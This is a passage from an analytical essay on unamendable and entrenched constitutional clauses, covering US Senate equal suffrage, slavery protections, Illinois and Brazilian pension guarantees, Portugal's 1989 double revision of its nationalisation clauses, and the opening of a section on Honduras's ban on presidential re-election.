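The strongest defence of equal suffrage is that there might have been no union without it. The vote of 16 July was close, and Delaware had instructed its delegates not to give up its equal vote. If the small states had walked out, the damage could easily have exceeded that from all the grants the Senate has since misdirected. But this doesn't show that the states would have rejected an equal vote that could later be amended. The convention first voted down Sherman's broader proviso, and no state left. Small states also had other protection, because amendments already needed the agreement of three quarters of the states.

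After the convention, Madison publicly defended the result. GPO's *Amending the Constitution* (2022), an official commentary on Article V, quotes his description of the exception in *The Federalist* as a "palladium", or safeguard, of the states' remaining sovereignty. Modern defenders add that a national majority concentrated in a few large states could neglect the rest of the country.

Some groups may need protection, but a state's size is a poor guide to which ones. Madison told the convention on 30 June that the real division was between states with slaves and states without. Later events supported him. In 1846 and 1847 the House voted to ban slavery from any land taken from Mexico, but the Senate, where slave states held about half the seats, never agreed. *The World’s Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* lists the equal suffrage clause among the constitutional supports of slavery.

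The bargain also now mostly benefits states that had no part in making it. Only four of today's 26 smallest states (Delaware, Rhode Island, New Hampshire and Connecticut) were among the original thirteen. Georgia was the third smallest state in 1790 and is now the eighth largest. States that joined later can reply that Congress admitted them on equal terms and that their citizens have relied on those terms. This reply has some force, but it supports compensating those states for a change rather than ruling one out forever.

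### Ways out that nobody has used

Compensation is the obvious way to obtain a state's consent, but a small state would be permanently giving up its equal vote in return for something less secure. If Congress promised Wyoming a subsidy by ordinary law, a later Congress could repeal that law, and Wyoming would have lost much of its power to object. The last few states to agree could also demand almost any compensation.

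Some scholars would therefore repeal the protection in Article V first and then reapportion the Senate. GPO considers this contrary to the plain text, and 38 states would have to ratify the repeal in any case.

A different amendment could keep every state's vote equal but reduce what the Senate may vote on. Britain did something similar in 1911, when Parliament took away the House of Lords' veto over most legislation. The text of Article V doesn't clearly forbid such an amendment, though a court might decide that an equal vote in a powerless chamber doesn't count as equal suffrage. Politics is a bigger obstacle than the law. Two thirds of senators would have to vote to weaken their own chamber, unless 34 states called a convention, a method the country has never used. Either way, thirteen states could block ratification.

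Article IV allows large states to be split without a constitutional amendment if Congress and the legislatures concerned consent. If California became six states, each would have close to today's average state population, and together they would elect twelve senators. But the party that expected to lose from the new seats would resist in Congress, and many Californians would rather keep one state government. The investor Tim Draper sponsored ballot proposals for six Californias in 2014 and three in 2018. The first fell short of the required signatures, and the state's supreme court took the second off the ballot. Kentucky, Maine and West Virginia broke away from larger states, but none did so to equalise representation.

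*Pack the Union*, an anonymous note in the *Harvard Law Review* (2020), proposed that Congress admit 127 neighbourhoods of Washington, D.C., as states, which would then supply the votes to amend the Constitution. The plan may well be lawful, but it would invite the next majority to do the same, and few politicians want to start that contest.

### The price of a hard amendment procedure

These difficulties come partly from the proviso and partly from Article V as a whole. Members of Congress have proposed roughly 12,000 amendments, of which 27, or about 0.2 per cent, have succeeded. *The World’s Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* counts fifteen amendments in the first third of the Constitution's life, seven in the second and five in the last. The most recent was ratified in 1992.

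Amending the Constitution has become harder as the country has grown, although the wording of the procedure is the same. The essay cites the legal scholar Rosalind Dixon, who argues that winning over 38 states is harder than winning over ten. She estimates that a threshold of about 62 per cent today, or 31 states, would be as demanding as 75 per cent was in 1789. Formal difficulty is only part of the explanation, because the states ratified four amendments between 1913 and 1920, and some people then worried that the Constitution was too easy to amend. Today, two closely matched, hostile parties can each block the other's proposals.

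The harm has mostly taken the form of workarounds. In *Why Amendment "Difficulty" Matters* (Balkinization, 2023), the legal scholar Stephen Griffin argues that Americans have avoided amendments since the early republic. Proposing one means conceding that the Constitution doesn't already allow what you want, and politicians who revere it dislike calling it defective. They have preferred to change its meaning without changing its words. Three of the largest changes of the twentieth century came about this way: a more powerful presidency, national regulation of the economy, and the permanent security state that followed the Second World War.

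Griffin thinks the economic change has done harm because many conservatives never accepted that it was lawful. President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal greatly expanded federal power in the 1930s, and the Supreme Court began to approve the expansion in 1937. Without an amendment to settle the matter, opponents could keep calling the expansion illegitimate, and litigants still challenge the authority of federal agencies nearly ninety years later. This account is plausible, though an amendment might not have ended the opposition. It also suggests that much of the harm from a workaround can take decades to appear.

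Judges can argue about what "due process" requires, but they can't reinterpret a rule that gives each state two senators. The legal scholar Sanford Levinson calls such provisions "hard-wired". The rule has therefore caused little litigation, and its harm lies almost entirely in the policies it has blocked.

### Two protections for slavery

Article V once contained another limit on amendment, which barred changes to two clauses of Article I until 1808. One clause stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before that year. The other required Congress to divide any direct tax among the states by population, which made it hard to tax slaveholders heavily. Delegates from the Deep South had insisted on this protection. The Heritage Foundation's *Prohibition on Amendment* notes that this limit was absolute but lasted only twenty years, while the Senate clause is permanent but allows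 a state to lose its equal vote if it consents.

The expiry date worked about as well as an expiry date can. In March 1807 Congress banned the import of enslaved people from 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. Conditions were favourable, because every state except South Carolina had already banned imports, and Virginia planters, who had enslaved people to sell, stood to gain from higher prices. The delay still did terrible harm, as traders landed about 40,000 captives in South Carolina between 1804 and 1807. Slavery also continued after the ban, and the enslaved population grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860.

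The tax clause better shows why expiry matters. In 1895 the Supreme Court used the rule on direct taxes to strike down a federal income tax. The states overturned the ruling in 1913 by ratifying the Sixteenth Amendment. If the delegates had protected the tax clause forever, a concession to eighteenth-century slaveholders might have left the modern federal government without its largest source of revenue, at least until the Court reversed its ruling.

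In 1861 Congress tried to protect slavery permanently. Seven southern states had seceded after Abraham Lincoln's election, and moderates hoped to keep the others in the Union and perhaps win back the seven. Thomas Corwin, a congressman from Ohio, sponsored a constitutional amendment to forbid any future amendment that would let Congress abolish or interfere with slavery within a state. The House passed it by 133 votes to 65 and the Senate by 24 to 12, exactly the two thirds it needed. In his inaugural address Lincoln said he had no objection to making the protection "express and irrevocable".

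Most Republicans already believed that Congress had no power over slavery in the states, so the amendment seemed to them a small concession, but it would have ruled out changing that rule later. War broke out in April, and only a handful of states ever ratified the proposal. Less than four years after passing it, Congress sent the states the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery.

It is uncertain whether the Corwin Amendment would have prevented an amendment abolishing slavery. GPO cites the legal scholar Douglas Linder's view that nobody can use Article V to add new limits on the amending power. The Corwin Amendment also did not forbid its own repeal, and it barred only amendments that gave Congress the power to abolish slavery, so an amendment that abolished slavery directly was arguably still allowed. But slaveholders' lawyers could still have argued strongly that abolition was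 void, and at best the country would have had to settle the question through litigation or force.

Many who voted for the amendment thought slavery was wrong but accepted permanence because they feared war. They gained nothing from it, since the seceded states did not come back. Drafters are most tempted to make permanent promises during a founding crisis, which is also when they are most likely to protect whatever the most dangerous party demands. An expiry date limits the harm from such a mistake, but it would also end the protection of a good rule unless people at the time chose to renew it.

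## Protected public pensions in Illinois and Brazil

Equal votes in the Senate have harmed Americans mainly by keeping Congress from passing some laws, and nobody can measure that harm exactly. The costs of promising money to individuals are easier to measure. Illinois and Brazil both protect public employees' pensions in their constitutions, but the protection has been stronger in Illinois, even though voters there can amend the pension clause. The state's courts have refused to let the legislature cut the pensions of people already in the system. Brazil's constitution forbids even amendments that abolish individual rights, yet many retired officials have had to hand back part of their pensions since 2004.

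### A clause written against underpayment

The Illinois constitution of 1970 makes membership in a public pension system a contract, "the benefits of which shall not be diminished or impaired". The clause was a response to decades of underfunding, according to the Illinois Supreme Court's decision in *In re Pension Reform Litigation* (2015). A state commission called the pension funds insolvent in 1917, and later commissions repeated the warning for decades. In the 22 years before the constitutional convention, the gap between what the funds owed and what they held grew from about $359 million to almost $2.5 billion.

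Henry Green, the delegate who introduced the clause, borrowed its wording from New York's constitution. New York had since fully funded its pensions, and Green hoped that Illinois legislators would also start paying for benefits once they could no longer cut them. But the clause protects only the benefits and doesn't require the state to set money aside for them. The state's pension commission asked for an exception that would allow "reasonable modifications" to keep the funds sound, but Green could find no other delegate to support it.

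Protection begins on an employee's first day at work and covers later improvements. Legislators can raise pensions by an ordinary majority, but they can't withdraw the increase from anyone who was a member at the time. The most expensive feature of Illinois pensions was added this way, after the convention. Retired employees were already receiving an annual rise of 3 per cent of their original pension. In 1989 the legislature made the rise compound, so that from 1990 each rise was 3 per cent of the previous year's pension. Later politicians therefore decided how much the founders' rule would cover, as they did with the admission of small states to the Senate.

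### What compounding is worth

Take a pension of $40,000. After 25 years of 3 per cent compound increases it has roughly doubled, to about $83,800. If inflation is 2 per cent, prices have risen by 64 per cent over the same period, so the pension's real value has changed by a factor of

$$\frac{1.03^{25}}{1.02^{25}} \approx \frac{2.09}{1.64} \approx 1.28$$

The retired employee can buy 28 per cent more than at the start. Under the rule before 1990 the pension would have grown by $1,200 a year to $70,000, a real gain of only 7 per cent. The result is very sensitive to inflation, as this table of changes in real value over 25 years shows:

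| Annual increase | 2% inflation | 3% inflation | 4% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, compound | +28% | 0% | −21% |
| 3% of the original pension (rule before 1990) | +7% | −16% | −34% |
| Half of inflation, up to 3%, of the original pension (most people hired since 2011) | −24% | −34% | −44% |

The real value of the 3 per cent increase therefore depends on inflation, as would that of any fixed sum per person promised after AGI. The Illinois Supreme Court noted that Social Security, the federal pension, had risen faster, by an average of 3.98 per cent a year from 1975 to 2014. But that average includes the very high inflation around 1980, before the Illinois increases compounded. American prices have risen by about 2.6 per cent a year since 1990, so the pension of someone who retired then was worth roughly a tenth more in real terms by 2025.

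### The 2013 reform

In December 2013, after several downgrades of the state's credit rating, the legislature cut the pensions of members hired before 2011. It raised the retirement age by up to five years for those under 46 and capped the salary that counted towards a pension. It also replaced the 3 per cent annual increases with a less generous formula and cancelled at least one increase for many members. Kwame Raoul, a sponsor of the bill in the state senate, said it would reduce the unfunded liability, the gap between what the funds owe and what they hold, by $21.4 billion.

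All seven justices of the state supreme court voted to strike the law down. By then the state had all but conceded that the law reduced benefits, and argued that a financial emergency allowed it to override the clause. The court replied that the clause had no exception for emergencies, although some of the constitution's other articles did, and that the constitutional convention had rejected one. It added that the crisis was foreseeable and that the legislature had largely caused it. Legislators could have raised taxes or adopted a new repayment schedule, but they had let a temporary income tax increase lapse while the case was in court.

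The reform exempted judges' pensions, so the justices weren't ruling directly on their own benefits. They still had an indirect interest, since a win for the state would have made it easier to cut judges' pensions later. But the pension clause's wording and drafting history gave them strong grounds for their decision.

The breadth of the ruling still surprised some lawyers. Skeel (2015), in *Pension Protection in the Illinois Supreme Court*, read the court as suggesting that the state can never reduce current or retired employees' pensions, however bad its finances. A year earlier, in *Kanerva v. Weems* (2014), the Illinois Supreme Court had held that the clause covers subsidies for retired employees' health insurance, which the text doesn't mention. Madiar (2016), in *Illinois Public Pensions*, discusses another ruling, against a reform of Chicago's pensions, in which the court rejected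 the city's argument that members would be better off overall because the same law made the city put more money into their funds.

### How Illinois could amend the clause

Three fifths of the members of each house of the legislature must vote for an amendment. Voters must then approve it, either by three fifths of those voting on the question or by a majority of everyone voting in the election. In 2012 legislators proposed a much milder amendment, which would have required a three-fifths vote to increase pensions. It failed, with about 56 per cent of those who voted on it in favour. A constitutional convention could also propose a change, and the state must next ask voters in 2028 whether to hold one.

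The Illinois Policy Institute's *Illinois lawmakers plan to short pensions by $5.1B in July* calls for a constitutional amendment as the only way to make structural pension reform possible. The institute is a free-market campaign group, and public employees' unions strongly oppose such an amendment.

Even a successful amendment might save less than its supporters hope, because Illinois voters can't repeal the United States Constitution's ban on state laws "impairing the obligation of contracts". The Illinois court said that the 2013 cuts would have failed that test too. An amendment could clearly change the terms for new employees, but the legislature can already do that. It might also change what current employees earn from future work, but it probably couldn't reduce pensions that people have already earned.

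### How much of the debt the clause caused

On 30 June 2025, Illinois's five state pension systems had an unfunded liability of $143.5 billion at market value, or about $11,000 for every resident. They held assets worth 48 per cent of what they owed. These are the official figures for the legislature's forecasting commission (Bae, Fast and colleagues, 2025, *Special Pension Briefing*).

Illinois's pension contribution for the 2027 financial year, which began in July 2026, is $11.9 billion. About $10.8 billion comes from the general funds, which pay for most of the services that legislators control. CBS News' *Illinois' projected $927M surplus could give way to $2.4B deficit next year* puts this year's general spending at roughly $56 billion, so pensions account for about 19 per cent of it. Worthington (2026), in *How Illinois' FY2027 Proposed Budget Addresses Long-Term Fiscal Sustainability*,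 puts all state spending, including federal money and earmarked funds, at $119.5 billion for 2025, and the full pension contribution is about a tenth of that.

Most of the state's pension contribution makes up for past underfunding. Bae and colleagues estimate that the pensions employees will earn this year cost the state $2.6 billion, or 21 per cent of its contribution. If earlier legislatures had paid on time, the state would now owe only that $2.6 billion, even with the same constitutional clause and the same benefits.

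The liability has grown by $125.9 billion since 1996. Insufficient state contributions account for 47 per cent of the increase, and changes in actuaries' assumptions, such as lower expected investment returns, account for another 27 per cent. Benefit increases enacted since 1996 account for less than 5 per cent, but that figure excludes the 1989 decision on compounding.

Much of the underpayment was lawful. A 1995 law set a schedule of contributions that started low and aimed to fund only 90 per cent of the liability by 2045, and legislators reduced payments further in 2006 and 2007. The Illinois Auditor General (2025) concludes that the method set by law "does not adequately fund the systems". This year's contribution is $5.1 billion below the amount the systems' actuaries calculated.

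A comparison within Illinois shows that the clause didn't make underfunding inevitable. Most local government employees outside Chicago belong to a separate municipal fund, which is covered by the same clause and invests in the same markets. Their employers must pay what the fund's actuaries ask for. In 2013 that fund held 96.7 per cent of what it owed, while the state systems held 41.1 per cent.

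The clause did not stop the state from underpaying into its pension systems, and there is little sign that it made the underpayment worse. It could have encouraged some underpayment, because employees who know that a court will enforce their pensions may put less pressure on legislators to fund them. But the state systems were about 42 per cent funded just before the convention, almost exactly the same as in 2013.

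The 2013 reform gives a better idea of what the clause itself has cost taxpayers, because without the clause those cuts would probably have taken effect. Suppose that the state had made the same contributions anyway and that the funds had earned 7 per cent a year from June 2014, when the law was due to start. By June 2025 the saving of $21.4 billion would have grown to

$$21.4 \times 1.07^{11} \approx 45 \text{ billion dollars}$$

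That is a little under a third of the present liability. The debt would probably have fallen by less, since legislators with this record might well have spent some of the savings. The savings would also have come out of pensioners' incomes.

### Who else has paid

The clause protects only people who have already joined a pension system. In 2010 the legislature created a second tier of much lower benefits for anyone hired from 2011 onwards. These benefits may be too low to satisfy federal law, which requires pensions for employees outside Social Security to be at least as good as Social Security's. Shaw Local's *Pritzker sticking to proposal to fully fund pensions* (2026) reports that legislators have set aside $75 million to fix this, though the pension systems aren't sure of the full cost. Unions say that the lower tier makes it hard to recruit and keep staff. A teacher hired in 2012 can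 do the same job as one hired in 2010 for a much smaller pension, partly because the legislature couldn't cut the pension of the one hired earlier.

The state can also pay members to give up benefits. Since 2018 it has offered a lump sum to retiring members who joined before 2011 if they exchange their 3 per cent compound annual increase for an annual increase of 1.5 per cent of their original pension. The governor's office says buyouts have reduced the liability by $2.9 billion, while the actuarial gains that Bae and colleagues list come to about $1.5 billion. Both amounts are small compared with the total debt. Buying consent is at least practical here, because each member decides alone and nobody can hold up the rest. If Congress tried to buy out the states' equal votes in the Senate, the last few states could block the deal.

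Governor JB Pritzker has proposed aiming for full funding by 2048 and using some of the money freed when older bonds are paid off. Worthington sees merit in his proposals but thinks that together they would do little to change the liability.

### The beneficiaries' case

Employees in Illinois paid their full share into the funds throughout. Most of the state's teachers don't earn Social Security through their teaching jobs, so a state pension may be nearly all they have to live on. Delegates in 1970 spoke of people who had worked many years for low wages, expecting a secure old age. A 75-year-old who learns of a cut has few of the options a 25-year-old has, such as saving more or choosing another career.

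The promise was also meant to give retired people security. If the state could cut pensions whenever money was short, it would shift the risk to them just when they most needed protection. The court also objected to an emergency exception because legislators could create the emergency themselves by failing to fund pensions. Green had said bluntly in 1970 that Illinois should either honour its pension laws or stop telling recruits that they had a pension.

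This is a strong case for protecting what people have already earned, but a weaker one for protecting benefits that current employees have yet to earn. Under the Illinois clause, someone hired at 25 in 2010 can go on earning a pension under the old formula until 2050. For most private-sector employees, federal law protects only the pension they have already built up and lets the employer stop further accrual. A fixed 3 per cent increase is also a poor way to provide security, since it gives retired people more than they need to keep up with prices when inflation is low and too little when inflation is high. An increase equal to inflation would suit the clause's purpose better.

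### Brazil's unamendable rights

Brazil adopted its 1988 constitution after two decades of military rule. Article 60 forbids Congress even to consider an amendment "aimed at abolishing" individual rights and guarantees, federalism, the separation of powers, or regular elections by secret and universal vote.

Article 5, which lists individual rights, provides that no law may harm an acquired right. Public employees' lawyers combined the two articles to argue that someone who has retired on certain terms has an acquired right to those terms, and that not even an amendment can take it away, because acquired rights are individual rights. The claim was worth a great deal because, under the old rules, officials could retire on their full final salary and then get the same pay rises as colleagues who were still working.

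In 1999 Brazil's Congress tried to collect pension contributions from retired officials through an ordinary law, but the Supreme Federal Court blocked it. In 2003, under President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, Congress amended the constitution to require retired officials to pay 11 per cent of the part of their pension above a threshold, generally 2,400 reais a month, which was ten times the minimum wage at the time. A retired official with a monthly pension of 4,000 reais would pay 176 reais, or 4.4 per cent of the pension.

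Two associations of public prosecutors challenged the amendment. In August 2004 the court upheld the contribution by seven votes to four. The majority treated it as a tax and held that a retired official has an acquired right to a pension but not to exemption from new taxes. But the court struck down the lower thresholds Congress had set for people already retired, so they paid on the same terms as everyone else.

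American judges have also distinguished between taxing a pension and cutting it, although a retiree loses the same money either way. Michigan's constitution, like Illinois's, provides that earned public pensions shall not be "diminished or impaired", but in 2011 the state's supreme court allowed the legislature to withdraw a tax exemption for them. Illinois still exempts retirement income from its income tax. Its legislators could end the exemption for all retired people by ordinary law, which would recover some of the cost of public pensions, though the Illinois court might not follow Michigan's.

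Brazil passed a larger reform in 2019, under President Jair Bolsonaro, through another amendment. It set minimum retirement ages of 65 for men and 62 for women, made pensions less generous, and raised contributions from higher-paid officials. The government expected it to save about 800 billion reais over ten years. The amendment let people who had already qualified for a pension keep the old terms, so the idea of acquired rights still limited what Congress would do. It also allowed governments whose pension funds were in deficit to collect contributions from less well-off retired officials. In 2024 the court was still hearing challenges, and several justices had voted against that provision.

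### Whether the narrow reading made the difference

Before the 2019 reform, Brazil's pensions took more than a tenth of national income, even though its population was fairly young. Brazil's clause was stricter than Illinois's, and it was less costly only in the sense that it did less to prevent reform.

Brazil's progress depended on the 2004 judgment. If two of the seven justices in the majority had voted the other way, retired officials would have had a right that no amendment could reduce, and Brazil would have been in a worse position than Illinois. However, the 2004 case concerned a constitutional amendment, while the Illinois court struck down an ordinary law. The Brazilian court had also blocked an ordinary law in 1999, and Brazil made progress when Congress amended the constitution, which it can do without asking voters. Illinois has never put a cut in existing members' pensions to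 its voters, so nobody knows how its courts would treat one.

The wording also mattered. Brazil's unamendable clause doesn't mention pensions, so the justices had to decide how a general principle applied to them, as courts in Norway and Germany have done with other principles. The Illinois clause names pensions and forbids any reduction, so its judges could have read it narrowly only by adding an exception that the drafters had refused. That precision has been expensive for Illinois taxpayers, but it gave employees a promise they could rely on when they took the job, while retired Brazilian officials learned what their acquired rights were worth only after they had stopped working.

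## Irreversible nationalisation in Portugal, 1976 to 1989

Portugal's 1976 constitution declared that companies the state had recently taken over would never return to private hands, and it forbade amendments that abandoned collective ownership of the main means of production. These rules were as precise as Illinois's pension clause and, like Brazil's clause on individual rights, unamendable. Portugal's parliament removed both rules in 1989 without replacing the constitution.

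### Why the drafters made public ownership permanent

On 25 April 1974, officers of the Armed Forces Movement overthrew a dictatorship that had followed a military coup in 1926. Within days of a failed right-wing coup in March 1975, the military-led government nationalised the banks and insurance companies. It then nationalised electricity, steel, cement and much of transport. The banks owned shares in many smaller firms, so the state acquired stakes in those too.

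*Portugal* (Violante, 2023) traces the policy to the belief that a small class had controlled both the economy and the government under the dictatorship, and that democracy would not be safe while this class kept its companies. Communists, Socialists, progressive Catholics and some liberals shared this belief. Even the centre-right Popular Democrats (PPD, later the Social Democrats, or PSD) accepted nationalisation and state planning in their first manifesto. Public ownership was also common in Western Europe at the time, and Portugal had started with an unusually small public sector.

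The Armed Forces Movement limited what the drafters could choose. Before voters elected the Constituent Assembly in April 1975, it made the parties sign a pact that bound the new constitution to protect the revolution's achievements and described the commitment to "a Portuguese socialism" as irreversible. The radical officers lost power that November, and a milder pact replaced the first in February 1976, but the economic clauses stayed in the draft. The Communist leader Álvaro Cunhal complained in *A Constituição, consagração das vitórias da Revolução* (1976) that the PPD and the conservative CDS, helped by some Socialist deputies, had tenaciously opposed the article listing the unamendable matters. Only the CDS voted against the constitution as a whole.

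### How the two articles worked together

Article 83 of the Assembleia Constituinte's original *Constituição da República Portuguesa* (1976) declares that all nationalisations since 25 April 1974 are "irreversible conquests of the working classes". Its only exception lets the state return small and medium-sized firms outside the basic sectors to private owners, if it acquired them indirectly and their workers do not prefer to run them themselves.

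Article 290 lists fifteen matters that every constitutional amendment must respect. Most are familiar democratic principles, such as universal suffrage, independent courts and the separation of church and state. But item (f) protects collective ownership of the main means of production, land and natural resources, together with the elimination of monopolies and large estates, and item (g) protects democratic planning of the economy.

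Article 83 is not on the list, so on paper two thirds of the deputies could have amended it, for example to let the state sell a brewery. But they could not have allowed the sale of most large companies, because that would have violated item (f). Article 290 is not on the list either, and this later proved decisive.

The constitution also barred any amendment until the second parliament, which began in late 1980. After each revision, deputies had to wait five years before the next, unless four fifths of them voted to start sooner.

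### Drift and the first workarounds

Support for the economic clauses weakened quickly. In 1977 the Socialist government passed laws that made it harder to expropriate farmland, set terms for compensating former owners, and defined which industries were closed to private firms. Violante recounts that some lawyers called these laws the first revision of the constitution because they departed so far from the promised transition to socialism. Portugal also applied to join the European Economic Community (EEC) that year, and in 1978 it agreed a loan programme with the International Monetary Fund.

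A right-wing coalition, the Democratic Alliance, won a majority in December 1979 and a larger one in October 1980. It tried to open banking to private firms by ordinary law, but the Council of the Revolution, a military body that still reviewed legislation, blocked the attempt. Amending the constitution required a two-thirds majority, and the coalition's 134 of the 250 seats left it 33 short, so it needed the Socialists' votes. In 1982 the Socialists agreed to abolish the Council and create a constitutional court, but not to remove the economic limits. The encyclopaedia article *Constitution of Portugal* says that governments were by then ignoring many of the economic clauses.

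The new court's rulings made the ban on reversing nationalisations easier to avoid. In 1983 a coalition of Socialists and Social Democrats opened banking and insurance to private companies. The court upheld the change in 1985, reasoning that Article 83 protected the companies the state had nationalised, not whole sectors of the economy. The state had to keep its banks, but private investors could set up new ones. In 1988 the court accepted a law that let the government sell minority stakes in public enterprises. The government sold 49 per cent of the brewer Unicer in April 1989, while Article 83 was still in force. Because the state kept control, the sale arguably did not reverse the nationalisation.

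Portugal joined the EEC in January 1986. Membership did not legally require privatisation, since the Treaty of Rome let each member state decide its own system of property ownership. Violante reports that the European Commission saw no conflict between membership and the nationalisation clauses as long as Portugal followed European rules. She still considers European integration the main reason for the constitution's transformation, because membership drew the country into a market economy that its constitution had committed it to leaving behind. This is persuasive as a political explanation, since membership gave centrist politicians a goal they valued more than the old economic programme and made large state monopolies look increasingly out of place.

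In 1987 the Social Democrats won 148 seats, the first single-party majority since the revolution. They were still 19 seats short of two thirds, but the Socialists had changed their minds. Working mostly outside parliament, the two parties' leaders agreed on a package of amendments in October 1988, and the deputies passed it in 1989.

### What the delay cost

The legal scholar Carlos Blanco de Morais estimates that irreversibility cost more than five billion euros. No published estimate, including his, separates the effect of the unamendable clause from other causes. Many public companies lost money, but governments also held down their prices and protected their workers' jobs. The early 1980s brought a debt crisis and a second IMF programme, and unemployment rose to 10.5 per cent in 1983, so private owners would have struggled too.

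It is also unclear how soon Portugal would have privatised without the clauses. The Democratic Alliance governed from January 1980, so the delay was at most about nine years. It was probably shorter, because large privatisations were still rare in Western Europe. Britain sold a majority of British Telecom in 1984, and France began its programme in 1986. If Portugal would otherwise have started at about the same time as France, the clauses delayed it by roughly three years.

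Even that delay had more than one legal cause. Without item (f), amending Article 83 would still have required a two-thirds vote, and the Socialists could have refused to support it, as they did in 1982. When they changed their minds, the next scheduled revision removed the ban. Making the rule unamendable, rather than merely hard to amend, therefore probably added little to the delay. It may have added something, because the ban gave reluctant Socialists a respectable legal reason to refuse.

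Some of the remaining harm was to Portugal's reputation. Jorge Braga de Macedo, an economist who later became finance minister, wrote in 1989 that as long as the document existed, "we have a symbol of impediments to open and competitive economic activity". The court had by then cleared a broad programme of liberalisation, so he was objecting partly to what investors would think on reading the text.

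Any harm the clauses prevented has to be weighed against these costs. Violante argues that the clauses were a defence against oligarchy and that removing them let some of the dictatorship's economic elite return. The Espírito Santo family, for example, bought back its former bank in 1991 and 1992. The bank collapsed in 2014, and its rescue began with 4.9 billion euros, most of it lent by the state. But public ownership did not reliably prevent such losses either, since the state's own bank, Caixa Geral de Depósitos, needed a large injection of public money in 2017. Portugal has also remained a democracy since the privatisations, so the drafters' greatest fear has not come true.

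### Double amendment step by step

The deputies of 1989 still had to deal with item (f), which on its face made their package illegal. Their way round it is known as double amendment, or in Portugal as double revision. In its standard form it has two steps:

1. Parliament amends the article that lists the unamendable matters and deletes one of them. This changes only the list. Public companies remain public, and every other article stays as it was, so supporters say that the amendment still respects the deleted principle.
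2. Parliament then amends the articles that contain the principle itself. The list no longer mentions it, so an ordinary two-thirds majority is enough.

Portugal's revision rules would have made this slow. Deputies had to combine all the changes approved in a revision into a single law, then wait five years for the next revision unless a four-fifths majority voted to start one sooner. If they had deleted item (f) in 1989, they could not normally have amended Article 83 until 1994.

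Instead, the revision law of July 1989 rewrote the list, which became Article 288, and at the same time removed the economic provisions that the old list had protected.

| Subject | Unamendable from 1976 | Unamendable since 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Collective ownership of the main means of production, land and natural resources; no monopolies or large estates | Coexistence of public, private, and cooperative and social ownership |
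| Planning | Democratic planning of the economy | Economic plans within a mixed economy |
| Local government | A role for grass-roots popular organisations | Nothing |

The same law replaced the ban on reversing nationalisations with a procedure for doing so. Parliament first had to pass a framework law by an absolute majority of all deputies, which it did in April 1990. The government could then sell whole companies, and over the next decade it sold banks, insurers, cement works, and large parts of the telephone and electricity companies. Violante describes the programme as one of the largest in Europe. By the turn of the century Portugal had one of the continent's smallest public sectors.

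In the current English text published by Constitute, the old language survives only in the preamble, which still includes a promise to "open up a path towards a socialist society".

### Whether it was lawful

Supporters of double amendment point out that Article 290 lists fifteen limits on amendments but does not include itself among them. The drafters could easily have added that limit, and supporters argue that nobody should infer it, because every such limit restricts what an elected parliament can do. Jorge Miranda, a constitutional scholar who had sat in the Constituent Assembly, held that the limits bind parliament while they remain in the constitution, but that parliament may remove them like any other provision. Two separate steps would still give the list some force, because the public would learn what was coming and could elect different deputies before the second vote.

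Supporters also make a practical argument: without double amendment, a country could remove an obsolete clause only by replacing its whole constitution.

Opponents of double amendment reply that a limit has no force if parliament can delete it. If the drafters had wanted to let two thirds of the deputies abandon collective ownership, they would have left out item (f). José Joaquim Gomes Canotilho and Vital Moreira, who wrote a standard commentary on the constitution, both rejected double amendment, and Moreira called it legally indefensible. Roznai also rejects it, because a parliament with only delegated power cannot enlarge its own mandate by deleting the restrictions on it. In his view, a clause that makes other provisions unamendable is itself unamendable, even if it does not say so. The same dispute over double amendment arises with the equal suffrage clause of the United States Constitution.

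Both sides had reason to object to the 1989 revision. Miranda's version relies on an interval between the steps, and there was none. For opponents, combining the steps only made the evasion more obvious. Yet few politicians or scholars objected strongly. The president could not stop the revision, because the constitution obliged him to sign any that parliament had properly passed. No court annulled it, and the legal question is still open.

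The Portuguese Communist Party did object, though mainly to the substance. In its 2010 proposal for constitutional amendments, *Projecto de Revisão Constitucional N.º 2/XI-2ª*, the party accused forces that never accepted the constitution of systematically trying to strip it of its character through successive revisions.

The opponents have the better legal argument. A ban on amending a principle makes little sense if the same majority can lift the ban and amend the principle on the same day. But Roznai's theory is a weaker defence of item (f) than of most unamendable clauses, because it relies on the authority of a people freely making their constitution, and here the army had dictated some of the terms before anyone voted. By 1989, parties that had won a large majority of the votes in several free elections wanted to remove the clause.

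The list that lost collective ownership in 1989 also protects independent courts and the right to oppose the government. The danger is that a party with two thirds of the seats could delete those protections in the same way. This has not happened so far, and parliament adopted none of the further changes to the list that deputies proposed in the revisions of 1992, 1997 and 2005. No Portuguese party has ever held two thirds of the seats alone, so the need for rivals to agree has probably protected these principles more than the list has.

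### Wording that would close the gap

Adding "this article" to the list would have answered the supporters' main textual argument. A more careful version would read: "No amendment, by whatever procedure, may alter or repeal the matters listed here, or this article, including this sentence."

Each part blocks a different way around the limits. The reference to "this article" stops parliament from deleting an item from the list and then removing the principle it protected. "Including this sentence" stops parliament from adding an earlier step, in which it first removes the sentence that protects the list. "By whatever procedure" matters because Article 290 applied only to "laws of constitutional revision", so parliament might have invented another kind of constitutional law and claimed that the limits did not cover it.

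No wording can stop judges from reading a clause narrowly, as Portugal's did in 1985 and 1988, or stop a country from replacing its constitution. If the drafters of 1976 had closed the gap, the parties of 1989 could have kept selling 49 per cent stakes and hoped that the court would eventually allow more. Otherwise they would have needed a new constitution. Writing one would have reopened the long list of social rights, which the Constituent Assembly had approved unanimously and most Portuguese voters did not want to lose.

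## The ban on presidential re-election in Honduras

Article 374 of Honduras's 1982 constitution lists the provisions that nobody may amend, including a ban on any president serving again. The list also includes Article 374 itself, which leaves no gap like the one Portugal's deputies used in 1989. The ban held for 33 years and contributed to a coup in 2009. In 2015 judges stopped applying it, without changing the text.

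### The ban and its penalties

Honduran presidents serve one four-year term. Article 239 bars anyone who has held executive power from becoming president or vice-president, according to La Prensa's *El artículo 239 de la Constitución prohíbe la reelección presidencial*. Anyone who breaks this rule or proposes changing it, and anyone who supports them even indirectly, must leave office at once and may hold no public post for ten years. Article 42 took away the political rights of people who promoted re-election, and the criminal code added five to ten years in prison (Landau, Dixon and Roznai, *From an unconstitutional constitutional amendment to an unconstitutional constitution*, 2019). Voters could not lift the ban because the constitution then barred any referendum on changing Article 374, according to Progreso Weekly's *Excerpts from the Honduran Constitution*.

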